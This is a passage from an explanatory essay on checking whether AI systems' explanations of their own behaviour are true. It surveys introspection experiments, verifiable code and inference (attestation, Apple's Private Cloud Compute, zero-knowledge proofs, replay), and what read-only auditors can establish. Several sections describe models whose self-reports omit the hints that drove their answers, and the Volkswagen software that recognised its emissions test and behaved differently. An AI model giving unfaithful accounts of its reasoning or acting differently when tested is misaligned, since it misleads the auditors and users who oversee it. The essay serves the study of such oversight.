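| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. For GPT-4o's trained preferences, that share rose from about 29% to about 55%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

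This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's account of its decisions more accurate. I would put less weight on the bottom half of the table, though,

 because the weights there weren't random. A model's idea of which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer comes from general knowledge, and an outsider with the same knowledge might report it equally well.

Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but they note that it leaves open whether second-order computation occurs. Plunkett and colleagues agree that they didn't test for introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may have stored a fact about Macbeth's tastes, which the model later reproduced without examining any decision. The reports also concern lasting preferences rather than a single run. A similar report from the office agent might establish that it generally gives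 privacy a lot of weight, but not that privacy was the reason Tuesday's email was stopped.

### The choice comes before the description

GPT-4o is closed, so Plunkett and colleagues couldn't examine its internals. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports, and saved copies of them during training.

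In an early checkpoint of the model with 32 billion parameters, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. In a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to make the intended choices before it could accurately describe how it made them. Smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports didn't catch up, and at 4 and 8 billion parameters the reports correlated negatively with the choices. A developer who fine-tunes a model therefore can't assume that its description of itself will stay accurate as its behaviour changes.

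Atkinson and colleagues think the difference depends on where the network stores the preferences. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and a mechanism for putting preferences into words can use only what earlier layers supply. When they disabled parts of the fine-tuning layer by layer, the accurate copy responded five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. They also retrained a 14-billion-weight model that had failed to report accurately, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly better.

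They then measured which parts of the fine-tuning mattered for choosing and which for reporting, in 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the overlap averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on some of the same parts as the choices. Measuring the overlap could also let a researcher assess a report without relying on its content, but an average difference between two groups doesn't show how far to trust one model's score.

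### A model that explains its own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions about their internal activations as well as their behaviour. They used existing research methods to find the correct answers and set three tasks:

- Describe a feature. If a pattern of activation appears on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
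- Predict the effect of activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from a different run. A researcher might run the model on "Paris is the capital of", insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy.
- Predict the effect of removing part of the input, such as a line reading "Hint: B" after a multiple-choice question.

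They trained each model to explain itself and trained other models to explain it:

| Task | Explained by itself | Explained by another model | Explained by itself without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| Patching in Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0 |
| Removing input from Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9 |

The feature scores are a language model's ratings out of 100, and the other scores are percentages of exactly correct predictions. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen.

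Li and colleagues take the advantage as evidence of privileged access, but close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B did just as well on the feature task. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a converter between the two models' activations. Singh and colleagues argue that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already processes activations in its own format and any other model needs a translation. Their explanation fits these figures well. The advantage is real, but it has more to do with the format of the activations than with introspection.

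The explainer is also a fine-tuned copy, while the model it explains stays unchanged. A developer who used this method would therefore have a second program that explains the first. This is a minor drawback for self-documentation, as long as the explanations are correct.

Predicting the effect of removing part of the input is the most promising task, because removing it is the counterfactual test for the source of a behaviour. Before training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. This matches studies of everyday explanations, in which models left hints unmentioned. After training, Qwen predicted the result exactly in 83.4% of cases.

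Deleting a single suspicious line and rerunning the model is still more reliable than asking about it. But if a system prompt has hundreds of lines, a trained explainer could suggest which ones to delete first. The training used short hints attached to exam questions, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on system prompts. Li and colleagues say people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

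### Noticing a change inside

Another way to test for introspection is to change a model's activations and ask whether it detects a change. The text contains no clue, so a correct answer requires privileged access to the model's internal state. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes reported detecting something.

Singh and colleagues suspected that models were only detecting that something was unusual, so they added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain word, without directly altering its activations. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reported an injected thought in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with the obsession prompt. It gave no false alarms on ordinary trials, so without the added trials it would have looked cautious but accurate. Llama-3.1-70B was better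 at detecting injections but had trouble distinguishing them from prompt manipulations. In one version of the test, it identified 40.2% of real injections correctly and mistook 37.6% for prompt manipulations.

Researchers found a simpler problem in experiments that ask a model to sort sentences by its own activations. The model is given some sentences with labels calculated from its activations, then has to label new ones. On one version of the task, a simple classifier matched or beat the model using only the words, before the model had processed them. The labels followed properties of the sentences, so a model could succeed at this version without reading its internal state.

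Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He altered part of a model's computation while it worked on an ordinary benchmark question, then asked the model whether anything had changed. He also included sham runs in which he altered nothing, so a model that always said yes would gain no credit.

Across more than 78,000 measurements, no model did better than chance. Ferrara's main measure is the probability that an altered run gets a higher detection score than a sham run, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models averaged about 0.5007.

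However, the activations in two of the models did contain the information, because a simple classifier that read them could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model that Ferrara fine-tuned for the task correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams, even though it had not been trained on those alterations. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence was lower after an alteration, and using this confidence alone to tell the runs apart gave a score of 0.647.

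Singh and colleagues found better detection in Llama-3.1-70B, but this doesn't contradict Ferrara's results, because that model is much larger than any he tested. Ferrara leaves open whether larger or closed models would do better. His fine-tuned model shows that training can connect an internal signal to a verbal report, but Singh and colleagues warn that such training may install a detector for one task rather than reveal a general ability. For now, an auditor who has the activations seems better off reading them directly than relying on the model's reports.

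### English that rebuilds an activation

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in English and then rebuild it from the description, also produce readable statements about a model's internal state without asking the model a question. Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one and *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always returns the average scores 0. According to Šekrst and Geld, the autoencoders for three Claude models score about 0.6 to 0.8. Each one reads a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network.

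A description can score well under the formula without being true or even in English, since a private code that the system could decode would score just as well. The descriptions are readable because Anthropic first trained the system on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for drifting from that style, so their fluency is not evidence that they are accurate.

The descriptions have still led engineers to real problems. Some suggested that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 were treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers investigated and found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

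Researchers can also edit a description of a model's activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In a similar test, they changed a description to say that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's outputs changed too. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as evidence of an underlying belief. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation might equally represent the task's instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, because the edit would have the same effect in each case.

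### Change the cause and watch the report

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for claims that a model's explanation draws on whatever produced its answer. Researchers often support such claims by showing that a few components matter a great deal, that an activation copied from one run affects another, or that a classifier can recover the relevant information. Each of these can be true even when the explanation doesn't use that information. A component may matter for all fluent writing, almost any activation copied from another run may disturb the output, and information can be present in a network without affecting anything.

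His remedy is to pair every intervention with a control that resembles it as closely as possible but carries no information about the proposed cause. Only the difference counts:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control.

Take a model that answers B to a question after reading that an expert had chosen B. Asked why, it says that it followed the expert. The claim to test is that this report draws on the same internal representation of the expert's choice that influenced the answer. Adapted to this case, the test would go as follows:

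1. Name the variable. Here it is the option that the expert chose, which is B in the original run and C in the comparison.
2. Establish that it affects the answer, by running the questions with and without the sentence about the expert. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the sentence made Qwen3-1.7B 68.3 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer that the expert had named.
3. Use a separate set of questions to find where the network represents the expert's choice. Fix that location before looking at the effect of any change, since otherwise it is easy to keep searching until something works.
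4. Write down the predictions. If the claim is right, changing the internal value from B to C should move the answer towards C. Making the same change while the model explains itself should move the report towards saying that the expert chose C.
5. Prepare the control by repeating the whole procedure with the expert's choices scrambled. Check that both interventions change the activations by a similar amount.
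6. Run both on new questions and subtract the control's effect. During the explanation, keep the original answer B in the text, so that the report can't change merely because the answer did.

Once the researcher has subtracted the control, there are four possible results:

| Answer moves towards C | Report moves towards C | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The answer and the report both draw on this representation |
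| Yes | No | No link established; the model may have reread the sentence about the expert |
| No | Yes | The report uses this representation, but there is no evidence that the answer did |
| No | No | Nothing, since the change may have been too weak or in the wrong place |

The test requires access to the model's internals. A small effect may not show up in the wording, so Eftekharizadeh measures shifts in next-token probabilities as well as changes in the written explanation. He counts a positive result only if it beats its control, and he takes a negative result to mean only that this particular intervention didn't establish a link.

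His own results show why the control matters. In three of the four models he tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, so he checked whether they drew on the expert's choice without mentioning it. In the most promising case, he found a direction in the activations that tracked the expert's choice almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Changing the activations along this direction clearly affected the explanation, and did so more than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled choices reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so most of it did not depend on what the expert had said.

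None of the apparent successes in the three main models passed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts. Switching the expert's choice also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer, and the model may have been responding to that instead.

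## How can anyone check that the code shown is the code that ran?

A link to a line of code proves little if the system was running a different version. Suppose the office agent refuses to email the payroll spreadsheet and links to rule 7 in a permissions file. The employee opens the link and finds the rule, but someone may have edited the file since the refusal, or the server may be running last month's software. Engineers can solve these problems one at a time, mostly with methods developed for distributing ordinary software safely.

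### From a file to a running machine

**A cryptographic hash** is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one comma in rule 7 gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the agent's log contains the hash of the permissions file at the time of the refusal, the employee can hash the linked file and compare. A match shows the files are identical, but the employee still has to trust the log.

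**A signed commit** is a saved version of code, in a version-control system such as Git, that a programmer has signed with a private key. The signature covers a hash of all the version's files and the commits before it, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved the version, but not that anyone installed it.

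**A reproducible build** lets people check that a program was compiled from the source code shown. Servers often run a binary, which a compiler produces from the source and which people can hardly read. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same binary, bit for bit. This takes some care because compilers often insert dates and folder names, which can differ between builds. Without a reproducible build, readers of the source have to trust whoever compiled the binary.

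**A public append-only log** makes it hard to give auditors one binary and customers another. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes such a log for the software on its Pixel phones. The log is a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes together in groups, and so on up to a single hash at the top. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If each group is a pair, the proof needs about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries, because each level halves the number of hashes. A consistency proof shows that a newer copy of the log still contains everything in the older one. Users also need to confirm that they all see the same top hash, since a dishonest operator could show different logs to different users.

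The log can expose malicious software signed with a stolen key. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* gives the example of a malicious phone software image with a valid signature. A user who looks it up in the log finds no entry and knows not to trust it. But a log only lists what a company has published, so a server could still be running something else.

**Hardware attestation** lets people check which software a machine loaded. As a protected machine starts, it hashes the software it loads, producing hashes called measurements. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the machine puts the measurements in a report and signs it with a key held in the protected hardware. The report can include a nonce, a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The signed report proves that a machine with that key loaded that software, as long as the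 hardware works and its maker has kept the keys safe.

The user's device has to check all this before it sends anything. It verifies the report, looks up the measurements in the log, and encrypts the request so that only the attested machine can read it. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* explains that without this encryption, a server could present a reassuring report and direct the request to a different machine.

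A measurement taken at startup also doesn't cover a settings file that the program opens later. If rule 7 is in such a file, the harness has to hash the file when loading it and include the hash in something the machine signs. Otherwise the chain identifies the program that checks permissions but not the permissions it checked.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has built much of this chain into Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It announced the system in June 2024. The aim is privacy rather than explanation, but a user who wants to know which program handled a request needs the same evidence. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

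1. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC code in an append-only log.
2. When a server starts, it accepts only code that Apple has signed. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads the list of permitted code, which nobody can change while the server is running.
3. The user's device receives a choice of servers and checks their certificates and attestations.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can decrypt it.
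5. The server processes the request, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and make changes. This helps with attestation as well as privacy, because a measurement taken at startup would be weaker evidence of what code is running if someone could load new code later.

Apple promises to publish each binary within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever is sooner. A phone may therefore accept a release that no outside researcher has examined yet. The log is still a good deterrent, because Apple can't remove the entry without detection.

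In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offered researchers tools to check the log, download the binaries and run a slightly modified copy of the server software on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple also released source code for some key components. It offers up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code and up to $1 million for a remote attack on users' requests.

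Much of the chain still depends on Apple, which designs the chips, certifies the servers, approves the software and publishes the log. The security firm Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024), a review based only on the announcement, that attestation would give users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple's expansion to Google's data centres partly addresses this. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026), attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

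### What outside researchers could verify

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed outside test in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and a research iPhone, and confirmed that Apple's devices use the PCC protocol and contain the program that validates a server's attestation. But they couldn't match the published source to the binaries, because Apple hasn't released all the source, its builds aren't reproducible, and the binaries lack the names that would help a reader understand them.

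Dittmar and colleagues also tested how the servers behave. Each device has a long-lived token, which shows that the device is allowed to use PCC, and a supply of one-time tokens for individual requests. In the published source code, the server checks the signature on the long-lived token. When they replaced that signature with zeros, the server processed the request anyway. They could also use the same one-time token between two and five times.

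These faults don't let an attacker in without a valid one-time token. They also don't prove that Apple was running unlisted software, because the researchers think the signature check exists but isn't switched on. Still, someone who had read only the source would have described the server's behaviour incorrectly. A setting elsewhere can make an accurate copy of the code misleading, as with the Claude Code settings file that overrides the one a team shares.

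Other companies offer parts of the same chain. Tinfoil (2025) says its users can check that a server is running code published on Sigstore, a public log service. Google's Private AI Compute is similar to PCC. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 21 person-days reviewing its architecture and more time on selected components, including its log. In its paper on the system, Google leaves deeper independent verification to later releases. An auditor's review is useful evidence, but it covers the system at the time of the review, whereas PCC's check happens before each request.

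### Proving that a secret rule was followed

All of this assumes that the developer is willing to publish the code. A tax authority might not want to publish its rule for choosing whom to audit, since people could use it to avoid an audit. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll, Joanna Huey and colleagues proposed a way for the authority to prove, without revealing the rule, that it fixed the rule before knowing whom it would affect and then applied the same rule to everyone. They call this property procedural regularity.

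The proposal uses two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The authority publishes

*c* = *H*(rule ‖ *s*),

where *H* is a hash function, *s* is a long secret random number and ‖ means that the two are joined together. The authority can't substitute another rule later, because it would give a different hash. The random number prevents outsiders from hashing likely rules until one matches.

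The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In this case the statement is that the authority knows a rule and a number that hash to *c*, and that this rule gives the result "audit" for this tax return. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The authority commits to its rule before it sees any returns.
2. If the rule involves chance, the authority generates the random numbers in a way that no interested party can control.
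3. For each return, it publishes commitments to the data and the decision, with a proof that the committed rule connects them.
4. The taxpayer receives what she needs to open the commitments about her own case, and checks the proof.
5. If a court or oversight body is entitled to see the rule, it can open the original commitment and confirm that this was the rule the authority used.

A company could do the same with the office agent's permission rules. The employee would then know that the company hadn't invented a rule after the fact to block this email, but she wouldn't know what the rule said, so the proof is a poor substitute for an explanation. The authority could also consistently apply a rule that is unfair to everyone it affects. And the proof takes the data as given, so it wouldn't reveal that the authority had recorded someone's income incorrectly.

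### Proving which weights produced an answer

The same tools work for a language model. The weights are a large file, so a developer can publish a commitment to them and keep the file private. Computing the commitment is fairly slow, but one commitment can serve many answers. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs about training, this step took between 124 and 142 seconds per billion weights.

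For each answer, the developer then proves that

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*),

where *y* is the output, *F* is the model's calculation, *W* is the committed weights, *x* is the input and *r* is the random seed that settles any choices between possible tokens. If *x* includes the system prompt, the proof also ties the answer to that prompt.

Such a proof would be of little use if checking it meant repeating the whole calculation. A simple example shows how to avoid that. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication. Suppose someone claims that *AB* = *C* for three matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns. Multiplying *A* by *B* in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. A sceptic can instead pick a random column of numbers *v* and check whether

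*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*,

which takes only 3*n*². If *C* is wrong, then *AB* − *C* has at least one row that isn't all zeros. When the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, and each number in *v* is chosen from all *p* possible remainders, that row multiplied by *v* comes to zero with probability 1/*p*. With a prime of about two billion, a false claim will almost certainly fail.

Practical systems extend this kind of random check to the whole model and replace the matrices with commitments. To hide the weights, they also mask the values that the proof reveals. The prover mustn't know the random numbers in advance, so the system usually derives them from a hash of the commitments the prover has already made.

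A proof of this kind requires exact arithmetic, but language models normally use approximate decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore defines a version of the model that uses only integers. For Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion weights, the integer version's top choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proof covers only the integer version, so a company that wants to use the proof has to serve that version to its customers.

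Solberg proved the calculation in all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. A proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation and cost about 6.4 cents for a request of this length. Checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. These proofs aren't zero-knowledge, so a company that kept its weights private would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

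The largest model in these comparisons is Llama 4 Maverick, with 400.7 billion weights, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves Maverick's output while keeping the weights hidden. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, it handles about 111 tokens per second when it processes 24 windows of 1,024 tokens together, or about nine seconds per window. However, by default each proof checks only the token that follows the window and assumes the model always picks the most likely token. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

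Proving times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, on Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model than Maverick. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) also needs storage for about 32 bytes of encoded data per weight, which would be nearly 13 terabytes for a model of Maverick's size. With these requirements, a company could prove a random sample of its answers, or the few that someone disputes, much more easily than all of them.

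Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation than proving all of it. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to all the activations of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network and the weights used to compute them. The client checks them in about 12 milliseconds. This gives weaker assurance than a full proof and discloses some of the weights.

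### Running the model again

Anyone who has the weights can do a simpler check by running the same input through the same model and comparing the outputs. A different output suggests that the provider wasn't running what it claimed. Engineers also replay inputs to find the cause of a behaviour, but for that they change one part of the system.

An honest provider can also produce a different result. *LLM-42* (2026) traces this to rounding in computer arithmetic, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because −10²⁰ + 1 rounds to −10²⁰. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order depending on its design and on how many other requests it is processing. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks,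 and every later token then follows from different text. *Hawkeye* (2026) concludes that an auditor can't just compare two outputs, because even a correct run may not match bit for bit.

One remedy is to make the provider's runs repeatable. *LLM-42* generates tokens quickly, checks them with the same model under controlled conditions, and discards any that don't match before the user sees them. The provider can then reproduce its own outputs, but an auditor would have to use the same procedure to reproduce them.

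The other remedy is to allow for small differences. An auditor can feed the provider's reply into a trusted copy of the model and check at each position whether the next token is one the copy would have picked, or nearly picked. Since the copy continues from the provider's text, a different choice at one near-tie doesn't throw off later checks. The auditor also needs the provider's random seed, because otherwise many different tokens would be acceptable. With a shared seed, *DiFR* (2025) detected from 300 tokens whether a provider had rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save money. Its score for separating rounded from honest runs was above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

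*TOPLOC* (2025) compares compact fingerprints of the model's activations instead of its tokens, and also tolerates variation between GPUs. It lists a hidden system prompt among the changes a provider might make. Replay can expose a hidden prompt because the extra text should shift many of the model's choices. However, an instruction that matters only in rare conversations might have little effect on the ones the auditor tests.

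Replay takes much less computation than a proof, roughly that of one more run of the model. It works today for models with public weights. For a closed model, the developer has to give an auditor access to the weights, and everyone else has to trust the auditor.

### If a company publishes its system prompt

Suppose an insurer publishes the system prompt of its claims assistant. A customer finds no instruction to discourage claims and concludes that the assistant was given none. The absence of an instruction is harder to establish than its presence. When users blamed a line in Grok's system prompt for its behaviour in February 2025, the line matched what Grok was doing, and xAI confirmed it. The customer has no such match to support her conclusion, and one extra sentence anywhere in the model's input could make it wrong.

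Before she relies on the prompt, she would need these checks:

| What she needs to know | What would show it | Is it available today? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees the same prompt, and the insurer can't quietly change it | A hash of the prompt in a public log | Yes, if the insurer chooses to use one |
| The harness sends this prompt and adds no other instructions | Published source code and a reproducible build | For some open-source software |
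| The server is running that harness with that prompt | Attestation that covers both | The hardware exists, but few services offer it to users |
| Her own request went to that server | A check by her device before it sends anything | On Apple devices that use PCC, and from some smaller vendors |
| The named model wrote the answer | Replay or a zero-knowledge proof | Replay for public weights; proofs for hidden weights mainly in research |
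| No other text influenced this conversation | A signed log of everything the model received | Developers can build this, but users of a hosted assistant rarely get it |

The last check is necessary because the harness may add customer records, web pages or tool results to the prompt, and these can also contain instructions. A complete log of her conversation would let her look for those instructions, though the insurer might have to remove other people's data first.

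Most users currently get none of this evidence. As Solberg points out, someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model receives only text. The customer's easiest option is to ask the assistant about several invented claims and see whether it discourages her. This tests how it behaves in those cases without relying on the published prompt.

### The right program can still do the wrong thing

Even a complete chain only identifies the software. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that attestation confirms the intended program is running but doesn't rule out flaws or backdoors in it. Someone still has to read and understand the code.

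In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested two programs that process photographs against a small imitation of Apple's checks, in which the client accepted any program with a valid attestation and an entry in the log. Both programs passed and returned identical images for all 27 test photographs. But one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data from which the researchers could reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly.

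The experiment shows that neither the attestation nor the output would reveal the problem if nobody examined the second binary. It doesn't suggest that Apple runs such a program. The researchers approved both programs themselves, and in a real system an outsider who examined the second binary might notice what it kept.

The chain also can't establish why the system behaved as it did. The office agent might attribute its refusal to a line in its system prompt. A log entry, an attestation and a proof about the weights could show the employee that this model received the line and produced the refusal, but checking whether the line caused the refusal would still take reruns without it.

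## What can an auditor with read-only access establish?

An auditor examines an AI system from outside, on behalf of a regulator or the public, and can ask for more than a company shows an employee who checks an agent's explanation. Auditors usually get read-only access, which lets them inspect code, logs or weights without changing them. What they can establish depends on which of these they can read and whether they can also run a copy of the system.

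### What each grade of access can answer

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals. An auditor may also get some of the material in between:

| Access | Questions it can answer | Questions it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | How does the system respond to these inputs? | How does it respond to others, and why? |
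| Documentation | What did the developer intend, and what problems has it reported? | Does the system match the description? |
| Source code and settings | What does the harness allow, block and send to the model? | Did this version run, and what does the model do with the text? |
| Logs | What happened in a particular run? | What did the harness fail to record, and why did the model act as it did? |
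| Weights | Is this the same model as before? | What do the numbers make the model do? |

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the office agent can email payroll files to outside addresses. With black-box access, an auditor can ask the agent to send one a few hundred times. The documentation gives the company's policy. By reading the code and settings, she can find out whether a rule blocks every route by which a file could leave, including routes nobody thought to test. The logs may show that a file has already left. But if no rule forbids the email and only the model's tendency to refuse prevents it, she has to study the model, and reading the weights won't be enough.

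Auditors have good reasons to prefer read-only access. If an auditor can edit a log, she can't easily prove that she didn't, and the company could blame her for anything missing. An experiment on the live agent might send someone's salary to the wrong address. If the agent misbehaves a week after the audit, everyone needs to know that the company's own engineers made the last change.

Read-only access can still expose confidential data. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that it had accidentally exposed a read-only query tool through its public transcript viewer. Because of a bug, an outsider could have used it to read unpublished evaluation data, including some about sensitive models.

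### The car that recognised its test

The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows what reading code can add to testing. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating on emissions tests. Regulators run these tests on a fixture that holds the car in place while its wheels turn, and the driver follows a published speed profile. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles, so software that tracks time and distance can recognise it. When Volkswagen's software did not detect a test, it switched off some emission controls, and some cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

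Repeating the official test would not have exposed this. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction *p* of the inputs an auditor might try, then *n* independent random tests will catch it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs on one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. Volkswagen's emissions software detected the standard test cycle, so running that cycle had almost no chance of showing how the car behaved on the road. The code for a rare behaviour is in the program whether or not it runs.

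In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) located that code by reverse-engineering the firmware, the software stored in the engine's Bosch computer, by hand. They also used Bosch's function sheets, which are diagrams of what each part of the firmware does. The sheets had reached websites for people who tune their own engines.

Once the researchers understood how the device detected a test, they wrote a program called CurveDiff to look for it in other firmware images (complete copies of the software). They found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 images they analysed. These covered eight years and more than a dozen vehicle models. The researchers also found a simpler, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X.

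The code alone wasn't enough to identify who was responsible. Bosch writes the firmware, and each car maker adjusts it by setting numerical constants. Contag and colleagues found strong evidence that Bosch had created both devices and that Volkswagen and Fiat had enabled them. Someone who read the program without the constants could have seen that a car was able to cheat, but not whether it did. The researchers saw no sign that the function sheets had been altered, but couldn't be certain the sheets were authentic because they came from the tuning sites rather than from Bosch.

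Better tests can also catch a defeat device. Fiat Chrysler came under investigation in Europe because its cars emitted much more on the road than in the official tests. *Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation, sets out a seven-step method for finding suspicious settings by testing vehicles, and tries it on two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars. Such tests can show that emissions rise when conditions change. But American rules allow some exceptions, for instance to protect the car from an accident, so it matters which condition the software checks, and the code is the best place to find that out.

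### No general method, but some proofs

CurveDiff looked for a device that the researchers already understood. A program that could read any code and decide whether it would ever misbehave would be much more useful, but Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules this out. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

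The proof is short. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program would ever email the payroll file. Take any program *P* and write a new program, *Q*, that does two things:

1. It runs *P* in a sealed simulation, where *P* can't send any real email.
2. If *P* finishes, it emails the payroll file.

*Q* sends the file if and only if *P* eventually finishes, so we could find out whether *P* finishes by checking *Q*. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

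The theorem still allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and proofs about particular programs, especially ones that engineers wrote with a proof in mind. In 2009 a group in Australia announced a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, matched its specification. A survey by D'Argenio and Köhl covers similar techniques for emissions software, including model checking, which systematically explores the states a program can reach.

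The office agent's permission check might be a few hundred lines long, so it seems realistic to prove that it never approves sending an attachment to an outside address. The proof would help only if every file the agent sends had to go through that check.

A model that accepts a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could prove things about the model itself by trying them all. Rice's theorem is therefore not the main obstacle. In practice there are too many inputs to try, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prompts of only ten tokens. It is also unclear what to prove, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "personal data" that would cover every file the agent might see.

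### A copy to run and alter

An auditor who can read the weights can hash the file, count the numbers in it and compare it with last month's version. She might find that training has changed almost every number slightly, but she won't know whether the model has become more likely to send payroll files.

An auditor can answer causal questions about ordinary code by reading it carefully. If the log shows that rule 7 blocked an email, she can work through the permission code without rule 7 and see whether the email would have gone out. Nobody can do this by reading a network with billions of weights. The auditor has to change something and run the model, and read-only access doesn't let her do that on the original.

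She therefore needs a copy as well. To find out whether the system prompt's line about personal data caused the agent to refuse, she could proceed like this:

1. Copy the weights, harness, settings and system prompt, along with the logged input from the run.
2. Replace the mail server with a dummy, so that no email leaves the building.
3. Run the unchanged copy 50 times. If it rarely refuses, the copy probably lacks something that mattered in the original run.
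4. Delete the line and run the copy another 50 times.
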